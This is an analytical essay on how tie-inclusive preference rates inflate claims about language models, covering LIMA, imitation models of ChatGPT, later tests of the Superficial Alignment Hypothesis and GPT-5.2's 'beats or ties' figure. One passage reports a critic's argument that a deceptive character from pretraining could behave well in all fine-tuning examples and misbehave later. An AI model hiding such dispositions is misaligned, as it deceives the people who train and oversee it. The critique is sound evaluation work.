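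About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They could prefer either answer or call the two equal in quality. Three workers rated each comparison, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The workers judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

That is a higher tie-inclusive rate than LIMA achieved against any commercial model. Gudibande and colleagues don't separate wins from ties in their text, but the imitation model won more often than it lost unless ties exceeded 40%.

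Tests with known answers told a different story. Natural Questions measures factual knowledge, and the table gives each model's score.

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After training on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

Broad imitation made both models less accurate. It also did not improve scores on tests of general knowledge or coding, even with more training data. Training on questions similar to the test questions did help, so fine-tuning can improve a narrow skill.

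The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model's explanation of a machine-learning method was well organised but completely wrong.

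Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers without expertise or much time can miss such errors. They had removed coding prompts because these workers couldn't review them reliably, so the human study left out some of the tasks on which the gap was easiest to measure. The 70% is a fair measure of how the answers looked to those raters, but poor evidence that the model knew as much as ChatGPT or could do the same work.

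### LIMA's argument, step by step

Zhou and colleagues' argument from preference rates to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis has four steps:

1. Raters often judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than those of leading models.
2. LIMA therefore competes with the state of the art.
3. LIMA had far less second-stage training than those models.
4. Second-stage training therefore adds little, and nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

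Concluding that LIMA "competes" is already generous. LIMA competed with DaVinci003 and perhaps with Bard, but GPT-4 won more than three times as many comparisons against LIMA as it lost.

The larger problem is that comparing LIMA with the leading models can't separate the effects of pretraining and second-stage training, because the models differed in both. LIMA started from Meta's LLaMA, Bard from Google's PaLM, and Claude, GPT-4 and DaVinci003 from their own companies' pretrained models. LIMA may have beaten DaVinci003 because LLaMA was a better starting point. It may also have lost to GPT-4 because GPT-4's pretraining was better, so losses like that one don't refute the hypothesis.

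Only the comparison with Alpaca 65B holds the pretrained model fixed. Raters preferred LIMA's answer in 53% of comparisons and Alpaca's in 26%, although Alpaca had 52 times as many training examples. This is good evidence that more examples don't automatically produce answers people prefer. But the training sets also differed in quality, and 52,000 examples as carefully prepared as LIMA's might have produced an even better model, so the result doesn't show that 1,000 are enough. Since neither model had RLHF, the comparison also can't show whether RLHF is necessary.

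Zhou and colleagues' side experiments give better and more direct evidence for the hypothesis than the 43% does, because they all used the same pretrained model, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Filtering the training answers for quality raised the average grade by about half a point, while adding more examples without more variety brought little improvement. These results are still limited to a small model and one AI judge's helpfulness grades.

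The paper could have tested the claim about RLHF by giving one copy of LLaMA 65B LIMA's training and another copy RLHF, then comparing the two on preferences and factual tests. That would have required far more than 1,000 examples, which is presumably why it left this comparison out.

Gudibande and colleagues exposed the weakness in the final step, which infers knowledge from preferences. The hypothesis predicts that a model can learn style from a few examples, so a measure that rewards style will make LIMA look good whether or not further training would have taught it anything besides style.

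### The critic's case and the replies

*MetaAI* objects to the counting of ties and the lack of benchmarks. It also argues that RLHF exists mainly to stop a model from producing illegal, false or abusive text, so a study of which answers people like can't show that RLHF is unnecessary. This is partly right. The LIMA study was a weak test of safety, with 30 prompts for one model. But companies also use RLHF to make answers more helpful, and preference studies do measure that.

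The post also argues, on theoretical grounds, that fine-tuning on a thousand examples of good behaviour can't rule out bad behaviour later. Pretraining data contain text by deceptive people, and a deceptive character could behave well in all thousand examples. One commenter replied that the hypothesis was never that fine-tuning would rule this out. The critic answered that the LIMA paper says a small set of examples can "sufficiently" tune a model, without saying what would be sufficient. Both have a point, but their disagreement is hard to settle because "sufficiently" is vague.

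Two other replies defend the evaluation itself. The first is that human judgement may be better than flawed benchmarks. This is a good reason to run both kinds of test, because a chatbot's style can sway raters without affecting its score against an answer key.

The other reply is that an 18% win rate against GPT-4, the best model available at the time, means more than the same rate against a weak chatbot. This is true, and it is the best case for LIMA's result. Few people in early 2023 would have expected so little fine-tuning to produce answers that raters sometimes preferred to GPT-4's. But the result shows only that LIMA sometimes wins, not that it is as good as GPT-4 or where a model's knowledge comes from.

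### Later tests of the hypothesis

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned two copies of the pretrained model Llama-3 8B, one on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task in question. They measured accuracy and also had GPT-4o compare the answers, using the LIMA study's instructions for judges.

| Task | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy | Neither | GPT-4o preferred the task copy |
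|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 14.2% | 0.24% |
| Questions that take several steps | 21% | 36% | 20% | 23% | 57% |

On maths, the LIMA copy's tie-inclusive rate was 98.6%, though it got fewer than a third as many answers right. The researchers attribute this to the judge's bias towards chatbot-style answers. On the multi-step questions, the copy's rate was 43%, the same as LIMA's against GPT-4. Human judges might have noticed more of the wrong sums than the language model did, but the maths result is still a clear warning against inferring ability from preference.

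Raghavendra and colleagues also found that a model learned the required style from about 100 examples, while its reasoning kept improving with thousands. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by allowing only simple changes to a pretrained model. These changes made it safer and less toxic, but a gap remained on maths and truthfulness.

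Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that much of this dispute comes from a vague definition. They measure the information needed to adapt a pretrained model to a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score. The program can use the model freely, but it must contain any prompt, training data or new weights it needs. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that short programs are enough for many difficult tasks.

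On the same kind of school maths, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. This strongly supports the idea that the model already had the ability. But reaching a model's best score could take a far larger program, about 6 gigabytes for one smaller model. A few examples can therefore improve a model's score a lot even though thousands more keep helping, which reconciles much of the evidence on both sides.

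The hypothesis has survived in a more limited form than the one in the LIMA paper. Its best support now comes from accuracy tests on a fixed pretrained model.

### How claims grow in retelling

LIMA's result became stronger at almost every step between the rating form and the news.

| Where | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rating form | Neither answer is significantly better | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, abstract | "equivalent" | A difference too small to call significant became no difference |
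| Zhou and colleagues, evaluation section | "enough to compete with the state of the art" | The 57% of losses to GPT-4 dropped out |
| The Decoder, article | Evaluators "preferred" LIMA's answers 43% of the time | Ties became wins |
| The Decoder, headline | LIMA "reaches GPT-4 level" | A preference rate became a level of ability |

The Decoder also reports 200 prompts instead of 300. This error is less serious, but it suggests that little of the study's design reached readers.

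Descriptions of GPT-5.2's result changed in a similar way, and faster. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, kept the announcement's "beats or ties" but described the 70.9% as a share of "common professional tasks" rather than of comparisons on well-specified tasks. Ethan Mollick said the model wins 71% of the time, which counts 21 percentage points of ties as wins. Mowshowitz, who quotes them both, also describes the figure as how often judges "preferred" the model's work.

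These people read AI news carefully, so carelessness doesn't explain much. "Beats or ties" is awkward to repeat, and "wins" is the obvious way to shorten it. A developer who expects people to shorten a result should lead with a figure that stays accurate when shortened, such as "wins 50%, loses 29%", which would have been just as easy to repeat.

### Was GPT-5.2 at or above expert level?

OpenAI also described GPT-5.2 Thinking as its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". The 70.9% alone doesn't establish this, because a model with no wins, 70.9% ties and 29.1% losses would get the same figure. The evidence is in the appendix, which reports 49.8% clear wins and 29.1% losses, a gap that sampling error is unlikely to explain.

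So the claim holds for the average comparison on these tasks, and OpenAI had a stronger case than its headline number suggested. But the claim needs qualifying, because graders still preferred the professionals' work in almost three comparisons out of ten. An expert whose work fell short that often might not keep a client, depending on how bad the failures were. The tasks were also well specified, whereas a large part of many experts' jobs is deciding what the task should be. "Graders preferred its work to professionals' more often than the reverse on well-specified tasks" would have been accurate and still impressive.

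### LIMA's sentence, rewritten

The LIMA abstract gives tie-inclusive rates against GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003. It leaves out Alpaca, the only baseline that shares LIMA's pretrained model and so the most relevant to the hypothesis. A version that reports what the study found, assuming one rating per prompt, needs three sentences:

On 300 prompts, most of which the authors wrote, crowd workers preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's in 57% of comparisons, preferred LIMA's in 18%, and found neither significantly better in 25%. They preferred Bard to LIMA by 42% to 33%, and LIMA to DaVinci003 by 44% to 35%, but the study was too small to show which model was better in either case. They preferred LIMA by 53% to 26% over Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on 52 times as many examples.
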